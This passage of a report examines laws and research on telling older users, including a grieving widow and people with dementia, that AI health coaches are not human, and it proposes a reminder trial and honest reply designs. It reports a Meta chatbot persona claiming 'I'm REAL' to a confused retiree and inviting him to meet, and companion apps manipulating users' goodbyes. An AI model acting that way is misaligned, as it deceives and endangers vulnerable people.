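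Health coaches appear in neither list. Article 31 requires human-like services that involve health care to meet the health regulators' rules as well, according to the full Japanese translation by another law firm, City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A coach is therefore not exempt from the Measures just because it deals with health. One that answered questions about stretching would probably count as factual question-answering. The widow's coach consoles her every evening and remembers her husband, so it very likely counts as emotional interaction.

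A general assistant that its user treats as a friend is harder to classify. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who asks an AI whether she can take her blood-pressure tablets with cold medicine. Her question is factual, but she also thinks of the AI as a companion that never loses patience when she repeats herself. The Measures define a service by what it provides, so her affection alone might not bring the assistant under them.

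Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are interacting with AI, not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must prominently remind her that AI is generating the content. Article 18 suggests a pop-up window but allows other conspicuous methods, so a coach with no screen could presumably give the reminder aloud. The article does not define the signs of dependence, so a company would have to decide whether a widow who talks to her coach every night shows them.

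Users must also get a notice after every two hours of continuous use. The notice is about the time spent and need not mention that the coach is a machine. Latham & Watkins' summary lists this among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone. If the widow talks to her coach for an hour every evening, she might never hear the notice, even though she spends 365 hours a year with the coach.

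Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks it to, by voice or otherwise, and forbids it from continuing the conversation to keep the user from leaving. That would outlaw the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Providers must also warn users before closing a service, if they can.

Article 15 requires services to give older users guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings about risks, and prompt answers to questions and requests for help. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft that regulators released in December 2025 would also have banned services from simulating older users' relatives. The final text bans virtual relatives only for minors. A simulated grandchild for older people, like Hyodol, would therefore have been illegal under the draft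 but is allowed under the final rules. The regulators say they want to encourage companionship services for older people, which may explain the change.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding mental condition. That could extend protection to younger adults at risk, for whom the Measures make no special provision.

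Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. But regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service. Beijing Review reports that several large platforms have suspended customised characters such as virtual romantic partners. One of these platforms is Doubao, the main chatbot in the Guangzhou survey.

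### State laws on companion chatbots

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the rules vary by state. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve state laws on companion chatbots as of 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect during 2027. More will probably follow, since state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*).

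New York has the clearest rule for adult users. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the beginning of any interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. There is no exception for systems that are obviously artificial. Because the widow's sessions last an hour, she would hear the opening notice every evening but never the three-hour reminder.

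This rule applies to her coach only if it is an "AI companion". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines this as a system that simulates a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A coach that asks, unprompted, how she has been coping since the funeral does all three. A coach that asks only whether she went for her walk may not meet the definition, even if it responds kindly when she brings up her husband. A company could therefore avoid the notice by removing the unprompted questions about feelings, but that might make the coach worse for a grieving person.

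*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires an AI companion to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. This is harder than reciting a notice. When the widow says that since her husband died she doesn't see the point, she may mean the point of walking or of living, and her coach would have to find out which.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to tell an adult that a chatbot is artificial only "if a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking it human. The EU's rule has the opposite default, requiring providers to disclose unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine, although the law firm ZwillGen likens the two. The California bill also makes no allowance for the actual audience, so a user with dementia who does not recognise a coach's synthetic voice has no right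 to a notice under this provision if a reasonable person would recognise it.

The law protects minors much more than adults. An operator that knows a user is under 18 must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial, and must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that she should take a break. The law does not require these reminders for adults, even those who are elderly and confused.

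California's law exempts a smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship across conversations nor produces responses likely to stir the user's emotions. The widow's coach does both, so it would not be exempt even if it ran on a smart speaker. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The laws due in 2027 will cover some coaches more easily. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska broadly define chatbots to include any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. These definitions would seem to cover a health coach unless it fits one of the exceptions. Washington's law will require providers to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Several other states forbid this only when the user is a minor.

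### When child protection reaches a widow

Two newer laws may affect older users by accident. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that on 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a law, effective 1 January 2027, against twelve kinds of "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots towards under-18s. The commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the restricted features include simulated emotions and the use of things a child confided earlier. He adds that every user gets the child's version until the provider establishes that the user is an adult.

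If Brinsa is right, a coach covered by the new law might not be allowed to tell the widow that it worries about her, or to bring up her husband the next day, until she proved she was over 18. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government ID. A clinic already has its patient's date of birth, but it is unclear whether its records would count as an age check.

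In September, California's governor signed a law with a similar effect. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Some companies may choose the second option, which would give older adults extra protection that legislators did not design for them.

### Health-specific laws

Other American laws apply because a program discusses health, whether or not it acts as a companion. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, doctors' offices and other health facilities that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. In a spoken conversation, the facility must tell the patient at the start and the end that AI generated the message, and it must explain how she can reach a human. If the widow's clinic runs her coach, advice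 about exercising with a bad knee would need this disclaimer, but a message about an appointment would not. The law does not cover a company that sells the same coach directly to her, and it exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed.

A user may find it more useful to be told how to reach a person than to be told that the coach is artificial. Neither New York's notice nor the disclosure required by Article 50(1) includes instructions for reaching a person.

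Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots requires a chatbot to tell users that it is artificial before they first use it, when they return after more than seven days away, and whenever they ask. A widow who talks to her coach every evening and never asks would be told once in Utah, but every evening in New York. The Utah law applies if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or if a reasonable person would think it could. Grief is not a mental illness, so a coach that offers condolences might fall outside the law, but one advertised as helping people through depression after a bereavement would be covered.

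Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, even if users are told that they are talking to an AI. The widow's coach could still discuss walking and suggest a bereavement group, but it is unclear how long it could talk with her about her grief before the conversation counted as therapy. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as other states with laws on mental-health chatbots.

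### One script for every market

A company selling the same coach in all these places could have it say "Hello, I'm an AI program, not a person" at the start of each evening, every three hours after that, and whenever the widow asked or seemed dependent. The coach would also give a notice about time after two hours. For a Californian clinic, it would explain at the start and end how to reach a nurse. These steps would satisfy most of the notice rules, but not Illinois's ban on AI therapy.

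The widow would not learn from the script whether the coach's worry is real, or whether the company earns a commission on what it recommends. The duty to identify a machine does not require disclosing either, though other laws may require some of this, such as the EU's ban on misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics. The script would also become false if a hidden operator took over when the program got stuck, as the EMPATHIC developers planned. She would then be talking to a person minutes after being told she was not, and none of these notice rules clearly requires anyone to correct the statement.

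## When does a notice fail to inform, and can reminders do harm?

The widow's coach could give every notice these laws require, and she might still think she was talking to a nurse. Or she might know that it is a program and still feel lost on evenings when it is switched off. A notice can help someone who doesn't realise she is talking to a machine, if she takes it in and nothing contradicts it. Researchers disagree about whether repeating the notice helps someone who already knows and is attached anyway, and some think reminders could make her lonelier.

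### Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet a chatbot that he seems to have taken for a woman. Horwitz reconstructed the case for Reuters from the chat transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family (*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, 2025). Reuters later won a Pulitzer Prize for its investigation of Meta (OECD, *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation*, 2026).

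Wongbandue was 76, and a stroke in 2017 had ended his career. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. On Facebook Messenger he messaged "Big sis Billie", a persona created by Meta. Billie flirted with him, proposed a meeting and gave him an address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March he hurried to catch a train to New York, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

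A health coach has no reason to flirt with users or invite them to an apartment, as the companion persona Billie did. But the notices that failed to inform Wongbandue were ordinary, and a coach for older people could easily use similar ones.

The chat opened with the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The man could have scrolled up, but someone who suspects nothing has little reason to. In a spoken conversation the notice disappears even faster, since the widow cannot scroll back to a sentence she half heard.

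One label, the letters "AI" in small type under Billie's name, did stay on the screen throughout. But a blue check mark, which Meta says is meant to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to her picture. A permanent label can fail too, if it is small and a more prominent sign suggests the opposite. The reader also has to know what the label means. Linda, a retired nurse, answered "It's a what?" when Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, looked at his phone and said, "Mom, it's an AI."

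Wongbandue repeatedly asked Billie whether she was real, and she replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" Horwitz reports that Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict bots from telling users that they were real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

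This was probably the most serious failure, because he was asking for the fact that the notice was supposed to give him. The transcript is only about a thousand words long, so a reminder after several hours of continuous use might never have appeared. A truthful answer would have reached him when he asked, and Julie thinks it would probably have deterred him. She may be right, although he also brushed aside his wife's objection that he no longer knew anybody in the city. His family could not tell him that Billie was a program, because they only found out the day after his fall.

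He also may not have been able to work out what the notice meant. Someone who reads "Messages are generated by AI" still has to infer that there is no woman, no apartment and nobody waiting, which is easy for most people. He had told Billie, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused, so the conversation contained evidence that a standard notice might not be enough. A clinic that offered him a health coach would probably have had the same information in his medical record.

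### What might someone with dementia make of a notice?

A notice informs a user only if she understands it, connects it with the voice she is talking to, and remembers it when it matters. Dementia can interfere with any of these. *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* points out that people with dementia may not remember a conversation with a robot the next day. If so, they may also forget a notice given in that conversation. But nobody seems to have published a study of how many people with dementia understand a notice that their conversational partner is a machine, or how long they remember it.

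The closest evidence is about robot animals. For *Robotic misinformation in dementia care*, Persson, Thunman and colleagues (2024) spent about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia homes that used robot cats and dogs. Some residents took the robots for living animals, some for objects, and others for something in between. When a care worker, Flora, showed a resident, Elisabeth, a robot cat without saying what it was, Elisabeth asked, "Is it alive?" and, a little later, whether it peed indoors. Flora said that "he" did not, and when Elisabeth asked the cat if it was hungry, Flora said that he did not eat any food. Flora's answers were true but did not reveal that the cat was a robot.

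*Sociology of emotion and affect*, which summarises the study, reports that ethical guidelines require staff to introduce such robots as robots. Care workers often followed the residents' feelings instead, and residents sometimes became angry because they felt manipulated into playing with a fake animal. Leaving the question open therefore does not reliably spare people distress. Persson and colleagues also found that residents could enjoy a "fake" animal and be frightened of a "real" one, so the truth does not always spoil the pleasure. A resident who hears an unfamiliar voice in her bedroom might likewise be relieved to learn that it comes from a machine.

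Believing that the cat is alive has few consequences for Elisabeth. If she believed that her health coach was a nurse, she might lie on the floor after a fall, waiting for the nurse to come. The case for correcting her is therefore stronger with the coach, even if staff could reasonably let her go on believing that the cat is alive.

Professionals expect the problem to depend on how advanced the dementia is. In *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, a caregiver thought that a client without advanced dementia would know that Pepper, a humanoid robot, was not a real person, but worried about someone with more advanced dementia. A participant in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* reported having seen people with dementia believe that robots were real. These are impressions from interviews, so they don't show at what stage a notice stops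 working.

Without data on how quickly users forget a notice, designers have no basis for choosing how often to repeat it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a group of users forget within 30 minutes that their coach is artificial, and half of the rest forget within the next 30. If the coach identifies itself only at the start of an hour's conversation, an average of about 54% of them remember during that hour. If it does so every 15 minutes, and each notice reminds everyone, the average rises to about 85%. But if it took a week for half of them to forget, the extra notices would do little except interrupt the conversation.

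Repeated reminders could also hurt someone who forgets them. Each one might be news to her, so she could be disappointed every evening to learn that her kind visitor is a program. Whether this happens is unknown. The Swedish researchers had a similar difficulty in their own study, so they regularly told residents about the research and their right not to take part, instead of relying on one explanation at the start.

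In a survey of 825 American adults, about 69% said that if they had dementia, they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable with their main supporter letting them believe that an artificial companion was a real human (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*). The figure was 73% among people aged 65 or over and 64% among younger people. People with a history of memory problems did not differ significantly from the rest.

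The respondents were mostly white, well educated and confident with computers, and they were predicting how they would react in a future when they might care about other things. Even so, the result counts against the common excuse for saying nothing, that an older person with dementia would rather not know. It also supports asking the widow what she would want while she can still answer.

### The argument against reminders

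*Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* is a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but think that laws requiring them at regular intervals could be ineffective or harmful for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper, and Campos-Castillo explains her reasoning in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026). Some steps in their argument rest on data, and others are inferences from it.

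| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People become attached to chatbots although they know that these are not human | Several studies of users |
| People confide in chatbots partly because they are not human | Some studies, though others point the other way |
| Confiding makes people feel closer to the listener | Decades of research |
| Reminders could therefore strengthen attachment | Inference |
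| Some users are sad that the companion supporting them is artificial | Recent research on users' experience |
| Reminders could therefore deepen the distress of lonely users | Inference |
| A reminder might lead someone to consider suicide in order to "join" the chatbot | Conjecture, prompted by a young person's final message |

Experimental evidence supports Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's first step, that people can become attached to something they know is artificial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. People given a relationship-seeking version were sadder when the conversations ended, by about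 six points on a 100-point scale. Their sadness also grew over the month, even as they found the AI less engaging. The trial did not test the effect of reminders.

The claim about confiding is less secure. In an experiment that Dolan described, people wrote more to "Sam", the supposed human, than to "Chatbot D12". A reminder could therefore reduce confiding, which would undermine the argument that reminders strengthen attachment.

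The paper's two claims about reminders are also in some tension. Reminders are supposed to be useless because users already know they are talking to an AI, yet reminding them is supposed to make them confide more or feel worse. Both can be true if a reminder draws users' attention to something they know but aren't thinking about. A widow absorbed in talking about her husband might be jolted by "I am an AI program", but the message might also make her think of calling her daughter. The argument does not show which is more likely.

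There is evidence of sadness, but it is ambiguous. One of the users studied by Nguyen and colleagues felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that there seemed to be no one else. That person was already thinking about the AI's nature, and the quotation does not mention a reminder. The sadness also seems to be mainly about having nobody else, which a company cannot fix by not telling users that its chatbot is artificial. Still, a reminder could bring the feeling back at a bad time. Laestadius's warning that it might make isolated people feel "even more alone" is plausible, particularly for a widow who sees the reminder in the evening.

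The suggestion about suicide is much weaker. Campos-Castillo points to a young person's last message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot, and to notebooks in which two teenagers had written about "shifting" to another reality. She acknowledges that outside stress and mental health problems may have led to both the chatbot use and the interest in shifting. Neither account of her argument describes a reminder that came before a death. The possibility is serious enough for researchers to watch for, but this evidence gives no reason to think that reminders cause more deaths than they prevent.

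WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports a concern that reminders may also encourage people to confide intimate matters without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer. The concern applies most clearly to commercial companion chatbots. A clinic's own coach might be covered by medical confidentiality, and if so, the better remedy would be to tell patients who can read what they say.

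### The case for reminders

A company usually cannot tell which users know they are talking to a machine. A user's understanding may also change, as it might for a widow whose memory is getting worse. Reminding everyone reaches the people who have misunderstood without the company having to identify them. Reminders seem worthwhile if they only briefly irritate everyone else, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they may do more harm than that.

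Users who start with a clear idea of what the coach is may also gradually lose it. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users came to see relationship-seeking AI as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and four weeks of use shifted their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a proposal that chatbots periodically break character and state that they are AI systems performing a role, though it adds that disclosure alone may not be enough.

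In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, the legal researchers Frei and Sparzynski (2025) argue that notices should explain not only that a companion is artificial but also that it cannot feel emotions or return the user's. They acknowledge that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and confiding, particularly among socially anxious people. They still suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where they think misunderstandings are riskiest.

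Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect almost the reverse to be safe. They think a reminder is most likely to hurt someone who has come to the chatbot because she is lonely, and may do less harm when the conversation is less intense. China's rule, which requires an extra reminder when a user shows signs of dependence, is closer to Frei and Sparzynski's view. Researchers can test this disagreement. A reminder while the widow is discussing her husband should loosen her dependence on the coach, make her feel worse, or perhaps do both.

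### What have experiments tested so far?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to repeated reminders over days or weeks. The nearest ones kept a label on the screen during a single conversation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested a plain notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human", in a banner that stayed in view while people discussed a real conflict from their lives. The notice made no measurable difference, and every estimated effect on how people saw the chatbot was below 0.08 standard deviations.

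*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* labelled the chatbot with both a card before the conversation and a banner during it. The results ruled out an effect on warmth towards the chatbot of more than about five points in either direction on a 100-point scale. Almost 98% of those shown the label remembered it afterwards, so few had overlooked it.

These results are weak evidence that a reminder every few hours would do little harm and little good, since a constant label is more insistent. But the participants had only just met the chatbot, so they had much less to lose than someone who has talked to the same coach every night for a year. Neither experiment measured loneliness or grief after the conversation.

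In the second experiment, almost 30% of the people who saw no label later remembered having seen one. They knew they had been talking to an AI, and probably assumed that something had told them so. A company that tests a notice by asking users whether they remember it could therefore get an encouraging answer that means very little. It would learn more by asking "Could Jennifer come to your house?" or "If you fell tonight, would she know?"

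### A trial that could settle the dispute

To test whether reminders help or harm attached users, researchers would need to recruit people who already use a coach. Suitable participants would be aged 65 or over, feel lonely, have used a coach for at least a month, and understand that it is a program. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups, in a place where the law requires no more than a notice on the first day. The coach would always answer truthfully if participants asked what it was.

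| Group | What the coach does, at most once per conversation |
|---|---|
| No reminder | Carries on as usual |
| Neutral interruption | Pauses to suggest a glass of water |
| Calm reminder | Mentions that it is an AI program while discussing something routine |
| Emotional reminder | Mentions this while the user is talking about something painful |

The glass of water is a neutral interruption, included because any interruption might annoy people or cut a conversation short. If it had the same effect as a reminder, the content of the reminder would not be the cause. Comparing reminders given at calm and emotional moments would test the disagreement about timing. In all four groups the software would record when a painful subject came up, so that researchers could compare similar conversations.

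The trial should last six months, since dependence may take longer to develop than the four weeks Kirk and colleagues studied. It should end with a planned two-week break from the coach. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, distress at separation rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so a study that never took the coach away could miss it.

The main outcomes would be emotional dependence and loneliness. Chen and colleagues' questions about dependence would suit older users but would need to be validated first. It would also be worth measuring, as Fang and colleagues did, how much people socialised and whether their use of the chatbot had become a problem. Participants could also rate their sadness each evening and wear a step counter. With their permission, researchers could check whether they confided more after a reminder.

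About 430 people in each group would have to finish the trial. That would give a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups and, if there were no difference, about an 80% chance of showing that any effect was smaller than that. If a quarter dropped out, the trial would need to start with about 2,300 people, not many more than Kirk and colleagues recruited.

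Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern would gain strong support if people who heard emotional reminders became sadder than those offered a glass of water, without becoming less dependent. If they became less dependent and saw more of other people, Frei and Sparzynski's proposal would look much better, even if the reminders upset them at the time. If no groups differed by as much as 0.2 standard deviations, the dispute would matter little for people who already know their coach is artificial, and lawmakers could design reminders for those who don't.

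People with dementia would need a separate, smaller study, because the main question for them is whether they understand a notice and how long they remember it. Over eight weeks, researchers could compare a written notice, a spoken one, and a spoken one that the coach repeats every 15 minutes. After five minutes, an hour, a day and a week, they would ask participants what they expected of the coach and record any distress. Participants would need to consent again at every session, with a relative or carer present who could stop the session.

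Even the larger trial could not rule out a rare, serious harm. If none of the roughly 575 people who started in one group were seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 190. The researchers would therefore have to exclude people in crisis, keep a clinician on call, and let an independent board end the emotional reminders early.

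## How can a coach be designed to support people honestly?

The widow learns from a notice that her coach is a program, but the coach's other sentences can support or undermine that notice. The coach's developers must also decide what it looks like, whom it contacts about her and how the service will end. They can get some guidance on wording from experiments. For the other choices, they can draw on advice from health bodies and from projects for older people, though most of that advice is based on judgement rather than trials.

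### Feeling with, feeling for and helping

Seitz (2024) compared several ways of sounding empathic in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*. In the first of three studies at Leuphana University in Germany, 355 people imagined having chest pain that spread to their arms and answered a chatbot's questions about it. All four versions of the chatbot asked the same questions and gave the same assessment, but three also made three or four empathic remarks per conversation. One claimed to feel with the user ("I can empathize well with your situation now"), one claimed to feel for the user ("I feel sorry for you"), and one offered help ("I will give my best to help you").

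Participants rated the chatbot's warmth and authenticity from 1 to 7. The authenticity questions were about whether it seemed to be faking, play-acting or pretending to be something it was not. In the third study, 361 people watched a video of nearly the same conversation, but with a human physician replying by text message.

| Type of remark | Chatbot's warmth | Chatbot's authenticity | Physician's authenticity |
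|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with | 4.91 | 4.42 | 5.20 |
| Feeling for | 4.94 | 4.55 | 4.96 |
| Helping | 4.78 | 4.90 | 5.02 |

All three kinds of remark made the chatbot seem warmer, but claims of feeling lowered its perceived authenticity by about a point, and offers of help lowered it by about half a point. In the second study, with 345 people, the chatbot had a name and a doctor's photograph. Claims of feeling still made it seem less authentic, but offers of help no longer made a significant difference. None of the remarks made the human physician seem less authentic, so people probably object to a machine making such claims rather than to the phrases themselves. An earlier experiment by Seitz, with 403 people, also found that emotional phrases reduced a chatbot's perceived authenticity, while caring behaviour increased it.

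Seitz argues that the loss of authenticity cancels out the trust that a chatbot gains by seeming warm. This would explain why the empathic chatbots earned no more trust overall than the plain one. But the physician's empathic remarks did not significantly increase trust either, although they did not make him seem less authentic, so there may be another explanation. The safer conclusion is that a chatbot seems both warmer and less authentic when it claims to have feelings. Even this evidence is limited to single conversations with people who had an average age of 26 and were imagining their symptoms.

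*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy* (2018), by Bingjie Liu and S. Shyam Sundar, had earlier reported a more encouraging result. According to Penn State's *Empathetic machines favored by skeptics but might creep out believers*, 88 volunteers used one of four health chatbots. The most successful chatbots used phrases like "I am sorry to hear that" or "I understand your anxiety about the situation". A more detached acknowledgement, "That issue can be quite disturbing", did less well. This is compatible with Seitz's finding that claims of feeling sound warm.

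Liu thought that most of the volunteers did not believe in machine emotions and so took the sympathy as a courtesy. Those who thought machines might have emotions reacted badly to it. This is tentative because there were so few volunteers, but it could matter more as beliefs change. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, belief that AI is conscious ended up about five points out of 100 stronger among people who talked to relationship-seeking AI than among those who talked to relationship-avoiding AI. A coach that keeps claiming to have feelings might therefore increase the number of users who find such claims unsettling. Seitz suggests that people who credit chatbots with more human abilities might instead find the chatbots' sympathy more authentic.

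### Three replies to the widow

The widow has told her coach that she did not go for her walk, and that she hasn't seen the point since her husband died. The table compares three possible replies. An asterisk marks a judgement supported by at least some experimental evidence.

| Reply | Honesty | Likely warmth | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. I know how that feels, and I've been worrying about you. Shall we try ten minutes tomorrow?" | Poor, because the coach has lost nobody and cannot support its claim to worry | High, at least at first* | Doubtful, because it passes over what she said |
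| "It sounds as if the walks made more sense when he was alive. When you say you don't see the point, do you mean of walking, or of more than that?" | Good, because it offers a guess that she can correct | Probably fairly high* | Good, because her answer affects what she needs next |
| "Walk for ten minutes tomorrow." | Good | Low* | Limited, because she has just questioned the goal |

The first reply may become less appealing with repetition. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, a relationship-seeking AI's friendly behaviors included simulating emotions and claiming to have had personal experiences. Users rated it 11 points more engaging than a relationship-avoiding AI on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but four points more engaging by the twentieth. They never found it more helpful, and after a month it had made no measurable difference to their emotional or social health.

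A coach that claims to have feelings can also make users feel empathy for it. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), people felt more empathy for a chatbot that expressed a lot of emotion than for one that expressed little, by nearly one standard deviation. A widow who already has enough to cope with may end up trying to reassure a coach that says it is worried. Some users dislike simulated empathy. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one who found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, though it also quotes another who knew the chatbot was a bot but felt it was trying to be understanding.

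*Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (Ouyang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the second reply. In the study, 80 Chinese students looked at still images of medical chatbots. The empathic chatbots named the user's likely emotion ("It sounds like you may be feeling worried"), called the concern understandable and suggested what to do. The others gave the same medical information neutrally. Students trusted the empathic chatbots more and were more willing to use them. In a pilot, 30 people rated the empathic chatbots as more empathic than the neutral ones (5.09 against 2.61 out of 7).

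This suggests that a coach can sound empathic without claiming any feelings. But every student saw both styles, which made the contrast obvious, and no chatbot in the experiment claimed to have feelings. Liu and Sundar's result also suggests that an acknowledgement can sound cold, but their sentence described the issue in general terms, while the second reply responds to something specific the widow said. That reply would also fit the usual definition of empathy in health care, which, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, is understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding.

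The third reply fails here because the widow may be telling the coach that she no longer wants to live. Plain instructions like these may still suit a reminder about tablets, and Seitz's participants trusted the plain chatbot about as much as the empathic ones.

None of these studies measured whether a reply helped anyone, so the last column of the table is based on reasoning alone. The second reply is the most useful mainly because of its question, which a developer could add to the first reply too. A fair trial would give all three replies the same question and vary only the sentence before it.

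A coach can offer help instead of claiming to have feelings, as Seitz recommends. *Empathy AI in healthcare* similarly reports that health replies convey empathy through statements about what someone will do. But an offer of help can also be false. One of Seitz's chatbots invited users to come back whenever they needed help of any kind, which would mislead someone whose coach can only talk. "I can give you the number of the bereavement group" is better, if the group exists and the coach has the correct number.

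### A name, a face and a voice

Seitz's second study gave the chatbot the name Jan and a photograph of a male physician. On average, its four versions seemed slightly warmer than the nameless ones in the first study (4.90 versus 4.72) and slightly less authentic (4.54 versus 4.82). Ouyang and colleagues found that a real human face on the screen increased students' trust, compared with less humanlike pictures. A company could reasonably object that a coach without a face would lose this added trust.

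However, some of the trust users feel because of Jan's photograph is trust in a doctor who isn't there. A user might rely on a doctor's training and duty to his patients, but the coach has neither. In a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, the American Psychological Association (APA, 2025) tells developers to reduce the features that make a chatbot feel human.

ElliQ, a desktop robot for older people, shows that a developer can design for honesty and keep some of the charm. It looks like a desk lamp and deliberately has no face, but it has a name, a voice and a distinct character. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the company, one as chief executive, so the paper is better evidence of what the company intends than of how the robot behaves.

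A name by itself seems harmless, since the widow needs something to call her coach, but "Nurse Jennifer" would imply a nursing qualification. Making the coach look like a toy also carries a risk. Hung, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, warn that robots resembling children or animals may make some care home residents feel infantilised.

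### "Are you real?" and "Do you care about me?"

ElliQ's code says that the robot will never present itself as human and will be open about what it knows and can do. Both promises matter when the widow asks, "Are you real?" If the answer is only "I'm an AI," she has to work out for herself what that means, which Thongbue Wongbandue may have been unable to do. A better answer would be "I'm a computer program, not a person. I can talk to you, but I can't come to your house, and I won't know if you fall."

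The question "Do you care about me?" is harder to answer. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a robot says it is sorry about someone's bad day and the person asks whether it really is. One response is to try to build robots whose empathy arises in something like the way human empathy does. The chapter compares this to building a castle with the original craftsmen's methods instead of copying its towers, and also discusses whether anyone should attempt it. Even if the attempt might succeed, a clinic that has to answer the widow tonight can't wait for the result.

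Her coach could say, "I'm a program, and I can't promise you that I care the way a person does. I can keep track of how you're getting on, and if you want someone to ring you, I can ask the surgery." This neither claims feelings nor flatly denies them, because either would go beyond the evidence. It also tells her what she can rely on, provided the surgery does ring her.

The answer may still disappoint her, perhaps on a night when she badly wanted a yes. Nearly all of the chatbot users Cao and colleagues interviewed already thought of AI empathy as programmed imitation, so many users would learn nothing new from the answer. For others, the disappointment matters, and the coach can reduce it by continuing the conversation and asking what made them wonder. A yes would comfort her more that night, but it would give her a reason to rely on concern that may not exist.

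### Relatives, carers and nurses

The widow's daughter may want her mother to walk every day, and may want to know when she doesn't. ElliQ handles the first wish sensibly, according to Berlinger and colleagues. A carer can suggest a goal, but the robot asks the user about it and promotes it only if she agrees. If she connects health professionals to the robot, they have more authority and can set medication instructions and appointment reminders themselves.

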